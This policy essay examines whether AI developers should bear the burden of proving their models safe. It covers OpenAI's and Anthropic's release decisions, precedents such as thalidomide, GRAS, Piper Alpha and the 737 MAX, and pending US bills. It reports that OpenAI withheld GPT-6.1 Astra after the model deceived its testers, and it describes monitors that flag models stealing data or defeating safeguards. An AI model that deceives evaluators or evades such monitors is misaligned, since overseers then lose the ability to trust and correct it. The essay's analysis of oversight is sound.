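A model can fall short of a bar because nobody has shown that it is safe or because tests have found a problem. Only the first would mean that OpenAI had reversed the burden of proof, and Jain gave reasons of the second kind. In the example of 1,000 models, GPT-6.1 Astra would have set off an alarm, and an honest developer would have held it back under either rule.

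Jain explained the decision by what the model had done, but OpenAI may have had a more complicated reason, based on its framework. If a model has High or Critical capabilities, the argument for its safeguards must hold up despite any tendency testers find in the model to undermine them. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor Critical for cybersecurity. If the new model was at the same level, deception in tests would have been dangerous in itself and would also have weakened the case for its safeguards. OpenAI would then have had to show that the safeguards worked anyway.

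The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can act on an alarm, but weaker evidence of how it responds to an unclear result. It also contrasts with OpenAI's unexplained decision about o3 in 2025.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier to hold back than the first model of a new generation would have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so customers still had new models to use. The company could keep working on a better-behaved successor.

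One refusal is little evidence of how often developers refuse. They do not have to announce the models they drop, so there may have been other refusals. They can also accept weak arguments without outsiders noticing. In this case, OpenAI confirmed its decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

### Waiting for evidence

OpenAI came closer to reversing the burden of proof in August 2026, while it was still developing Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

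Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller experiments to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

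For that run, a lack of evidence was enough reason to wait, as it would be under a proof-first rule. But OpenAI was also responding to signs of danger, including a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI imposed the hold on itself and could decide when it had enough evidence to lift it.

OpenAI applied a stricter version of the same idea to individual alerts. Automated monitors now check training and testing for signs that a model is stealing data, gaining unauthorised access or defeating safeguards. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

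Under this rule, staff do not have to prove that the model did anything wrong. OpenAI specified in advance how long staff have to investigate and what happens if they are still unsure, which leaves much less room for lenient judgment than a word such as "acceptable". The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

The doubt about Astra's hacking ability delayed its release but did not prevent it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and it launched GPT-6 Astra the same month with stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company could write that standard and then decide that its own model met it, so the length of any halt depended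 largely on its own work.

OpenAI has also moved some decisions ahead of a model's release. According to its *safety overview gpt 6 astra*, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, went further, saying that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

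An earlier decision can prevent harm that occurs before release, since a model can attack other systems or sabotage research while only employees are using it. It also lets managers stop before they have paid for the whole training run or promised customers a launch date. But if the same managers judge the evidence, deciding earlier does not make their judgement more independent.

### What staff, courts and the public can do

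Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the full text of each risk report. They can compare it with the public version and object if the redactions hide something important. If each of them had an independent 1% chance of speaking up about a bad argument, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. But colleagues' chances of speaking up are not independent. They may all trust the same experts or assume that someone else has checked, and many would gain from the company's success.

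The full reports also have fewer readers now. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. Most of those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions, because the company wanted to protect its most sensitive information as it grew.

Employees can anonymously report a breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect whoever made the report from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. But the policy lets the chief executive and the officer decide whether an argument is adequate, so accepting a weak one is not in itself a breach. The procedure is therefore better suited to reporting skipped steps than to challenging poor decisions.

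An employee who loses the argument can resign and explain why in public. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. A resignation can warn outsiders about a problem they could not have seen, but it also removes a sceptic from the next decision.

Employees have more power when many threaten to leave together, though they do not always use it in favour of caution. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. This showed that staff can defeat the people meant to oversee management, although the dispute was not about whether to accept a safety argument.

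The law gives developers a reason to be truthful. California can penalise a large developer for misleading statements about catastrophic risk and for breaking its own published framework. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). They could face claims under securities law if they misled investors about a serious risk.

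These penalties work better against false statements of fact than against poor reasoning. If a company claimed that its safeguards covered all traffic when it knew they did not, investigators could check the claim against its records. A claim to have a "strong argument" is harder to disprove, because it is partly an opinion and the company has not defined "strong".

Developers can also limit which of their promises have legal force. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic likewise addresses laws such as California's in separate compliance documents. A regulator may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that a company makes only in its more ambitious policy, although a misleading statement could still be unlawful wherever it appeared.

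Fear of bad publicity can make a company keep its word even when no court enforces it. OpenAI explained why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so it would be awkward for the company to release another model that deceived its testers just as much. This pressure depends on outsiders learning what the tests found, and publicity can also discourage caution. When OpenAI slowed its work in August, Axios described it in a headline as the company that had blinked first.

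### Competition and freedom to change the rules

Axios reported OpenAI's pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies had similar ambitions but reached opposite conclusions about their own work, and Axios thought this could put them on different release schedules. A developer that waits bears the losses from the delay, while everyone benefits from the reduced risk.

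Anthropic has promised to delay when it is in the lead, which is when it has the least to lose by waiting. The promise covers models that cross the company's threshold for automated research, and it lasts only until Anthropic has a strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

It is reasonable to ask more of the leading developer because, if nobody else has a comparable model, withholding it delays the risk. A developer level with its rivals might achieve much less by waiting. The leader can also use the time for safety research without immediately falling behind.

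But the promise no longer applies if the delay uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to produce a strong argument. If it stops considering its lead significant when only two months remain, and its rivals keep advancing at the same pace, it could go ahead after four months, five months before the argument would be ready. A proof-first rule without this exception would hold the model back for the full nine months.

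Anthropic also decides whether it is in the lead. Companies often keep their most advanced models private. OpenAI discussed Astra's hacking ability in August, before launching the model in September, but a competitor could have kept a similar model secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether the promise applies. Since Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, the promise has depended mainly on what it believes about its competitors.

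OpenAI has given itself a different exception, which applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements in that case, according to a company statement quoted in *openai says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them.

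A developer can also change its rules without pointing to a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes, but outsiders have no right to a waiting period in which to object.

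Some of these revisions strengthened oversight. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose when it had redacted a public report.

The July revision also changed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate constant, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The company gave a reason for the change, and the threshold had been hard to define. But the people who proposed the change also decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate, and the threshold determines when some of the company's strictest promises take effect.

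## Industries that moved the burden of proof

Lawmakers have put the burden of proving safety on American drug companies, food companies and aircraft makers, and on companies that run oil platforms in British waters. The laws differ on who accepts the proof and what happens if nobody checks it.

### Drugs that went on sale unless the regulator objected

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. Congress changed this after a liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the new law required manufacturers to apply before selling a drug and show that it was safe. But the application took effect automatically if the agency did not act within the time limit, which Clarke's *50 Years Ago* gives as 60 days.

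The manufacturer wrote the argument and the FDA reviewed it, but the FDA had to make a decision only if it wanted to refuse. A weak application would therefore succeed if the reviewer was too busy to read it carefully.

In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide in the United States. Many pregnant women in Europe were already taking the sedative for morning sickness. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, its newest reviewer, because her supervisors expected an easy case. The agency had seven full-time and four part-time staff to review all of the country's new drug applications.

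Kelsey and two colleagues found no data on long-term effects. The doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to clinical studies, and omissions made it hard to determine the drug's composition and strength. Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide was dangerous. On 10 November 1960, just as her time ran out, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which started a new 60-day period, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

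Merrell sent more studies, but Kelsey rejected those too and asked for more data every 60 days. The company's staff phoned her, visited her and complained to her superiors. Early in 1961, she read a report of nerve damage in long-term users, and she also asked Merrell to explain any effects on pregnancy. The company had done no lengthy studies of pregnancy and was unwilling to pay for one.

In November 1961, thalidomide's makers withdrew it from European markets after doctors linked it to babies born with missing or deformed limbs. This surprised Kelsey, who had objected to the drug largely because "there was no evidence that it was safe". She had refused it while the case was unclear, as a proof-first rule requires, and it turned out to be one of the most harmful drugs of the century. More than 2,500 babies in Germany were severely affected, according to WETA. West Germany had about 55 million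 people and the United States about 180 million, so the German rate would have meant roughly 8,000 American cases, but the FDA found 17.

Some of the 17 mothers had got thalidomide abroad, but others had taken tablets from Merrell, which was already giving the drug away. The company had told the FDA that 50 doctors were running trials, but it had sent 2.5 million tablets to 1,000 doctors, and more than 20,000 Americans had taken them. It had also told the doctors that they need not worry much about keeping records, so this use produced little evidence. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap, because employees and selected customers use models before then.

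Congress addressed both weaknesses in 1962. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, and an application no longer took effect automatically when the review period ended. Before testing a drug on people, companies had to submit the results of animal tests and a plan for the human tests. They also had to prove that their drugs worked, which the 1938 law had not required.

Companies had been responsible on paper for proving safety since 1938, although Kelsey later thought the most important change was that they had become responsible for it. The new law changed what happened when a company failed to prove safety, or when nobody checked. If the FDA had too few reviewers, drugs that would have gone on sale unexamined under the old rule now stayed off the market, including the good ones.

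### What the stricter drug law cost

American companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs containing a substance never before sold as a medicine) from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report these figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, where they try to estimate how much of the fall was due to the 1962 law.

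In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman had modelled how the number of new drugs followed demand for medicines from 1948 to 1962, projected the model forward, and attributed the whole shortfall after 1962 to the law. He also found that experts rated fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962, so the law had not mainly kept out useless ones. He concluded that the lost drugs cost consumers much more than the law saved them.

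Grabowski and colleagues objected that Peltzman's shortfall included the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. Scientists might have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and better methods of testing for side effects had made research more expensive whatever the law required.

Britain is a rough control, because these changes affected it too. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. The researchers estimated statistically that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. They expected this to be an underestimate, because Britain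 had also tightened its rules and British companies had to meet American requirements to sell drugs in the United States.

Much of the cost may have come from what companies had to prove rather than from the new default. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. The comparison therefore measures mostly the cost of proving effectiveness, of supervised trials and of longer reviews. A rule requiring AI developers to prove safety before release could avoid the first of these costs, because they would not have to prove that their models were useful. Delay would be harder to avoid. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

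Some critics think the law did more harm than thalidomide. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted by Econlib, argue that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster and has caused deaths for six decades by reducing the supply of good drugs. They are right that Kelsey kept thalidomide out of pharmacies under the old law, and proof that it helped people sleep would not have revealed its harm to fetuses. But the new law controlled drug trials, which were one of the ways thalidomide had reached American victims. It also ended automatic approval, so safety no longer depended on a reviewer repeatedly restarting the review period.

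Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that delaying a drug can also cause harm, because people waiting for it may use treatments outside the FDA's control that are unsafe or don't work. If a regulator held back a frontier model, some of its intended users might turn to one with weaker safeguards. Mulligan also finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, which suggests that the speed of a review can matter as much as its strictness.

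The law was more lenient toward old drugs than new ones. The FDA had approved more than 3,400 drugs for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and it then had to check whether they worked. By 1984, it had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use (Karst 2016, *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*). The remaining third or so had not passed. That share is much higher than Peltzman's figure of under 10%, although Peltzman counted only new substances and the FDA also reviewed combinations of existing ones.

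Companies could keep selling a drug while its case was open. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a few cases still open, including one on amphetamines, and one that the agency closed only in May 2026. Companies kept selling these drugs for more than 60 years while questions about them remained unsettled. A proof-first law for AI would also need a rule for models already in use. If it exempted them, a developer would have a reason to release a model of doubtful safety before the law took effect.

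### Food companies that declare their own ingredients safe

Congress also put the burden of proof on companies that add chemicals to food. Since 1958, a new additive has needed the FDA's approval, but Congress exempted substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. Congress meant the exemption for common ingredients. A company can decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies, and under the FDA's interpretation of the law, it doesn't have to tell the agency.

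The company can therefore write the safety argument, choose who reviews it and accept it. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013), a research and policy organisation, estimated that of roughly 10,000 chemicals allowed in American food, the FDA had not reviewed about 3,000 and did not know of about 1,000. The company still formally bears the burden of proof, but it can start selling an ingredient as soon as it is convinced by its own evidence.

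Companies have been able to notify the FDA of these decisions voluntarily since 1997. Thomas Neltner and colleagues studied who made the 451 decisions reported by 2012. Employees of the manufacturer made 22% of them, according to *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) from Pew Charitable Trusts, whose researchers co-wrote the study. Employees of a consulting firm the manufacturer had selected made another 13%, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

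Expert panels made the other 290 determinations, but no independent third party selected the experts for any of them. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, or 44%. Few people seem to do this work, and those who regularly do it depend on companies to choose them again. Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on companies in much the same way before the experiment there.

The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because it contains only decisions that companies were willing to show the regulator. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that companies usually rely on employees, consultants or experts whom they choose and pay, with no apparent effort to limit conflicts of interest. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) later concluded that these conflicts persist.

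In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, a defender of the industry replied that critics should be pleased to see such an experienced toxicologist on so many panels. He also suggested that a company's own evaluation could be a first step before an impartial panel looked at the ingredient. But a panel that the company picks provides expertise more than independence.

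Neltner and colleagues measured who made the decisions, not how many were wrong. Most of these ingredients may well be safe despite the conflicts of interest. But the regime makes mistakes hard to find. If an ingredient slightly raised the rate of a common disease, researchers would struggle to trace the cause, especially if they did not know the ingredient was in food.

The food rule is the closest parallel to a frontier developer that writes, grades and accepts its own safety argument. It is stricter in one respect, because qualified experts must generally agree that the use is safe, based on evidence available to them. An argument about an AI model would not meet that standard if its most important evidence was redacted. But the strict wording has limited effect because the company decides whether it has met the standard.

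In March 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending self-declaration. In August 2026, the agency proposed making the voluntary notices mandatory (Masterson, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). Companies would have to tell the FDA when they add a new substance to human or animal food (PBS News, *What additives are in your food?*, 2026).

Ingredients that qualify would still not need approval. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that FDA officials confirmed this at a webinar in October 2026 and said the change would give the agency and the public a clearer picture of what enters the food supply. The reform would therefore take food regulation about as far as California has gone with AI, with companies disclosing their decisions but still making them. Mandatory notices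 could still help the FDA find and challenge bad decisions, which it cannot do for substances it does not know exist.

### Oil platforms and the Piper Alpha disaster

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started fires that killed 167 people. The night shift had apparently started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance, and leaking fuel ignited.

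Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published its report in November 1990. He found that senior managers had been too easily satisfied with the permit system for maintenance work, assuming it was working because they had heard of no problems. He also found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how well the company managed safety.

British offshore regulation had relied heavily on detailed rules about equipment. Buhl and colleagues explain that safety cases became popular after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that such rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of a whole system. A single mistake could still cause a disaster on a platform that complied with each rule.

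Cullen recommended that operators write a safety case for every platform and that a regulator decide whether to accept it. He also wanted a different regulator. The Department of Energy had been responsible for both safety and encouraging oil production, so the government moved safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no such conflict. Regulations followed in 1992, and once a transition period ended in November 1995, operators needed an accepted safety case to run an existing platform.

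The operator still writes the argument because it knows the platform, but the platform cannot operate unless the regulator reviews and accepts that argument. Advocates of safety cases for AI usually have this arrangement in mind.

No fire or explosion on a British platform has killed nearly as many people since. That record is weaker evidence than it seems. Britain had produced gas or oil offshore for about 20 years before Piper Alpha. If disasters on that scale happened at random once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 33 years since 1993 would be

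e^(−33/20) ≈ 19%.

A record this good would therefore not be very surprising even if the reform had achieved nothing. At the old rate, the chance of seeing no disaster would fall to 5% only after about 60 years. That rate is itself a guess, since it rests on a single event.

Smaller accidents provide more data. The Health and Safety Executive has collected reports of offshore oil and gas leaks since October 1992, and the number has fallen substantially. Collecting these reports was one of Cullen's recommendations, so there is no comparable series from before his inquiry. Companies had also started to improve their platforms before the new regulations, and the government had required emergency valves on pipelines since 1989. The fall is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from safety cases, the new regulator or the shock of 167 deaths.

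### The 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer

American aircraft regulation also appears to require proof of safety first, since an airline can't carry passengers on a new design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. But the FAA has long delegated much of the certification work to employees paid by the manufacturer. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

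Delegation is easy to justify, because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to repeat their work. Commercial flying also became extremely safe during the decades when the FAA used delegation, so the practice does not inevitably lead to disaster.

The 737 MAX showed how putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer could fail. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if it seemed to be pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a faulty reading could set it off repeatedly. During testing, Boeing raised the most the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Official reviews found that the FAA's certification engineers did not fully understand MCAS or how much it had changed.

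A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Together, the crashes killed 346 people.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the House transport committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. In a simulator test years earlier, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

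Their position made it hard to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. An independent regulator had formally certified the aircraft, but it had relied on people whose employer wanted the aircraft certified.

The burden of proof also reversed once the aircraft was in service. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. Two days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already grounded the 737 MAX, the FAA said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the aircraft the next day, when new evidence linked the two crashes.

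Before certification, Boeing would have had to explain why the aircraft was safe despite a crash that nobody fully understood, but once the plane was certified, the FAA waited for evidence that it was dangerous. A rule requiring AI developers to show that a model is safe could weaken in the same way if it applied only at release. The regulator would also need the power to reopen its decision when new evidence undermined the developer's original argument.

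In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors may not interfere with that employee's work. The agency must also examine critical new design features itself before delegating work on them.

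The reform kept delegation and tried to make the delegates more independent. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegates had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them.

### Who decides when the company has the burden

In all these regimes, the company had the burden of proof and wrote the argument. They differed in what happened next:

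| Regime | If the question is unsettled | Who reviews the argument | Who accepts it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–1962 | Sale after 60 days, unless the FDA objects | The FDA, with few staff | Nobody has to | Kelsey blocked thalidomide by restarting the clock |
| US drugs since 1962 | No sale | The FDA | The FDA | Stronger control, but fewer and more expensive new drugs |
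| US food ingredients declared safe | Sale, if the company is satisfied | People the company employs or selects | The company | About 1,000 chemicals unknown to the FDA |
| British oil platforms since the 1990s | No operation | The Health and Safety Executive | The Health and Safety Executive | No comparable disaster, for reasons that are hard to separate |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No certificate, but continued flying once certified | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | The FAA, relying on those employees | Two crashes and 346 deaths |

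The food and aircraft regimes suggest that putting the burden of proof on a company achieves much less when the company, or people who depend on it, can declare the burden met. The GRAS exemption openly gives food companies this power. Boeing gained it gradually as the FAA delegated more work, while the formal rule stayed the same.

These examples are a biased sample, because people study thalidomide, Piper Alpha and the 737 MAX for having been disasters, while successful delegation attracts little attention. The regimes also differ in much more than who makes the decision. For example, an aircraft crash is visible within minutes, while a harmful food ingredient might go unnoticed for decades.

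Independent regulators also make mistakes, and they have a reason to refuse too often, just as companies have a reason to approve too often. An official who approves a harmful drug like thalidomide can expect public blame, but few people will hear of the patients who might have benefited from a drug that nobody developed. The drug figures suggest that excessive refusals can do considerable harm. If lawmakers gave a regulator the power to accept or reject safety arguments for AI, they would also need a way to detect mistaken refusals, such as published reasons and a right of appeal.

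### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Of the regimes in the table, only the offshore one relies on safety cases as such, and its accident record cannot isolate their effect. Research in other industries has not established that effect either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the evidence in *Safety Cases* (2021) and called it weak. All three work at the University of York, where much of the modern method originated, so they had no obvious reason to disparage it.

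The main study of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. According to Buhl and colleagues, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. But people who have spent years on a method may overrate it, and few have built the same system without it. Habli and colleagues describe reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

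They also think safety cases should be compared with other methods, not judged only on whether they do any good. A safety case takes money and effort that engineers could spend on other safety work, such as meeting detailed technical standards. It could therefore find real problems and still leave a system less safe than the alternative would have. Researchers have hardly begun to compare safety cases with other methods.

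A controlled experiment would be difficult. Companies keep most safety cases confidential and would not pay to assure the same system in two ways. Serious accidents are also so rare that a study could run for decades without one occurring. Habli and colleagues outline a study comparing three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a list of hazards showing that each risk is tolerable, and the documents required by an existing software standard. Researchers would first check whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count software-related safety incidents over five years.

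Habli and colleagues suggest that how much a safety case helps may depend on how new the system is. A clearer argument might make little difference for software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but it might prevent incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. They also cite a rule of thumb that a safety case needs more detailed argument, more evidence and more independent review when both the problem and the solution are unfamiliar. On that view, frontier AI needs the most demanding safety cases.

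Another of their examples, which matters even more for self-grading, is that research might find safety cases help only when their writers expect a regulator to review them rigorously. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible and fits what happened with the Nimrod. If it is true, evidence from British oil platforms would be of little use in judging a safety case that an AI developer accepts by itself.

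Supporters of safety cases acknowledge that they often go wrong. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, arguments written after the system is finished, and paperwork for its own sake as weaknesses in current practice. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports criticism that safety cases have sometimes made safety management worse by encouraging a "tick-box" approach. Like Leveson, Hawkins wants people writing safety cases to look for ways the system may be unsafe, and expects this to help more than new notation or software.

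### What frontier AI lacks

Engineers who write a safety case for an oil platform can use decades of records on how often pipes leak and valves stick. AI developers have records of misuse and of models misbehaving, but no statistics on catastrophes, because none has happened. They can't calibrate their estimates against past disasters, and a regulator could not use accident rates to tell whether its standard was too strict or too lenient. The regulator would have to judge safety arguments largely by their quality.

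AI also changes faster. If a regulator took 27 months to approve a model, as the FDA did with drugs around 1970, the developer would probably have replaced it several times by then. Buhl and colleagues see this speed as a reason to prefer safety cases to detailed rules, which can become outdated before anyone revises them. But the speed also makes safety cases harder to review properly. Offshore regulators can learn from many similar platforms, while an AI regulator might have to judge a new kind of model, with new kinds of evidence, every few months.

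Much of the expertise is inside the companies, although several governments have set up institutes to build their own. A regulator that lets companies choose their methods may never form its own view of which ones work, and Buhl and colleagues warn that it could come to rely on the industry's view. Because judging a safety case is subjective, a weak one might pass, or officials might favour a company without anyone being able to prove it. Long and partly secret documents would make either problem harder for the public to detect. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits.

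However, a reviewer does not always need to know as much as the company. Kelsey knew less about thalidomide than Merrell did and didn't discover that it caused birth defects, but she could see that the studies were poor and that the claims went beyond them. METR saw similar faults in Anthropic's staff survey. Finding such faults takes fewer people than repeating the developer's research.

An AI regulator's job would also be easier because it would have only a handful of frontier developers to examine, all rich enough to pay for a thorough review, whereas the FDA's eleven reviewers had to deal with every new drug in the country.

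## Bills that would let government refuse a release

Members of Congress have begun to propose a regulator that could block frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None of the four is law. Schiff announced his bill on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends a month later, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

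All four proposals would put the Department of Commerce in charge and give the government some way to stop a model. That power does not by itself shift the burden of proof to developers. If officials can block a model only after proving that it is dangerous, release is still the default.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model with inconclusive biological-weapons tests gives its safety argument to an external reviewer. The reviewer finds the argument inadequate, as METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research, but does not conclude that the model is dangerous.

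### Stopping models without a procedure

No statute gives a federal agency the job of approving models, but the Commerce Department has stopped some. Rep. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Developers are therefore less free to release models than the state laws suggest.

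If government improvises its power to block a model, the developer can't be sure what it has to show or how it can appeal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, supports letting government block models quickly but thinks the first use of this improvised power permanently damaged American relations with allies. He would prefer a formal mechanism that a company could promptly challenge in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model.

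### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring proof of safety before release. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the model, and the government could refuse its release.

The developer in the example would have unclear tests and a bad review, so the regulator would have little reason to approve its model. The model would also stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing, unless the law treated a missed deadline as approval, as the 1938 drug law did.

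The standard for granting a licence matters as much as the requirement to have one. If the regulator asked only whether a model was more likely to be safe than not, it would probably approve this one despite the bad review.

### Government evaluators and an 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

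Whether the invented model could be released would depend on how officials wrote the standards. If a standard required developers to show that a model could not help a novice build a weapon, the invented model would fail. If the standard only set maximum test scores, the model could pass, because it scored just below the danger level. The Secretary could still step in, but would then need a reason to think the model was dangerous.

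Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, says companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before a model is widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This could require a convincing argument that the model is safe, or only a complete set of tests. Requiring only the tests would be closer to a trial's burden of producing evidence than to its burden of persuasion.

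Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but the sponsors describe them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Nobody has shown that the invented model poses such a danger, so its developer could release it during those 18 months.

The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could change a release decision even if no official intervenes. If liability made the developer in the earlier example bear half of society's loss instead of a tenth, its cutoff would fall from a 20% chance of danger to 4.8%, the same as society's. The effect would be smaller for a catastrophe that cost more than the company could pay. Liability for unintended actions may also not cover a terrorist's deliberate misuse of a model.

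The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Officials could then act well before a developer had a finished model and had to argue that it was safe.

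### Audits and emergency orders

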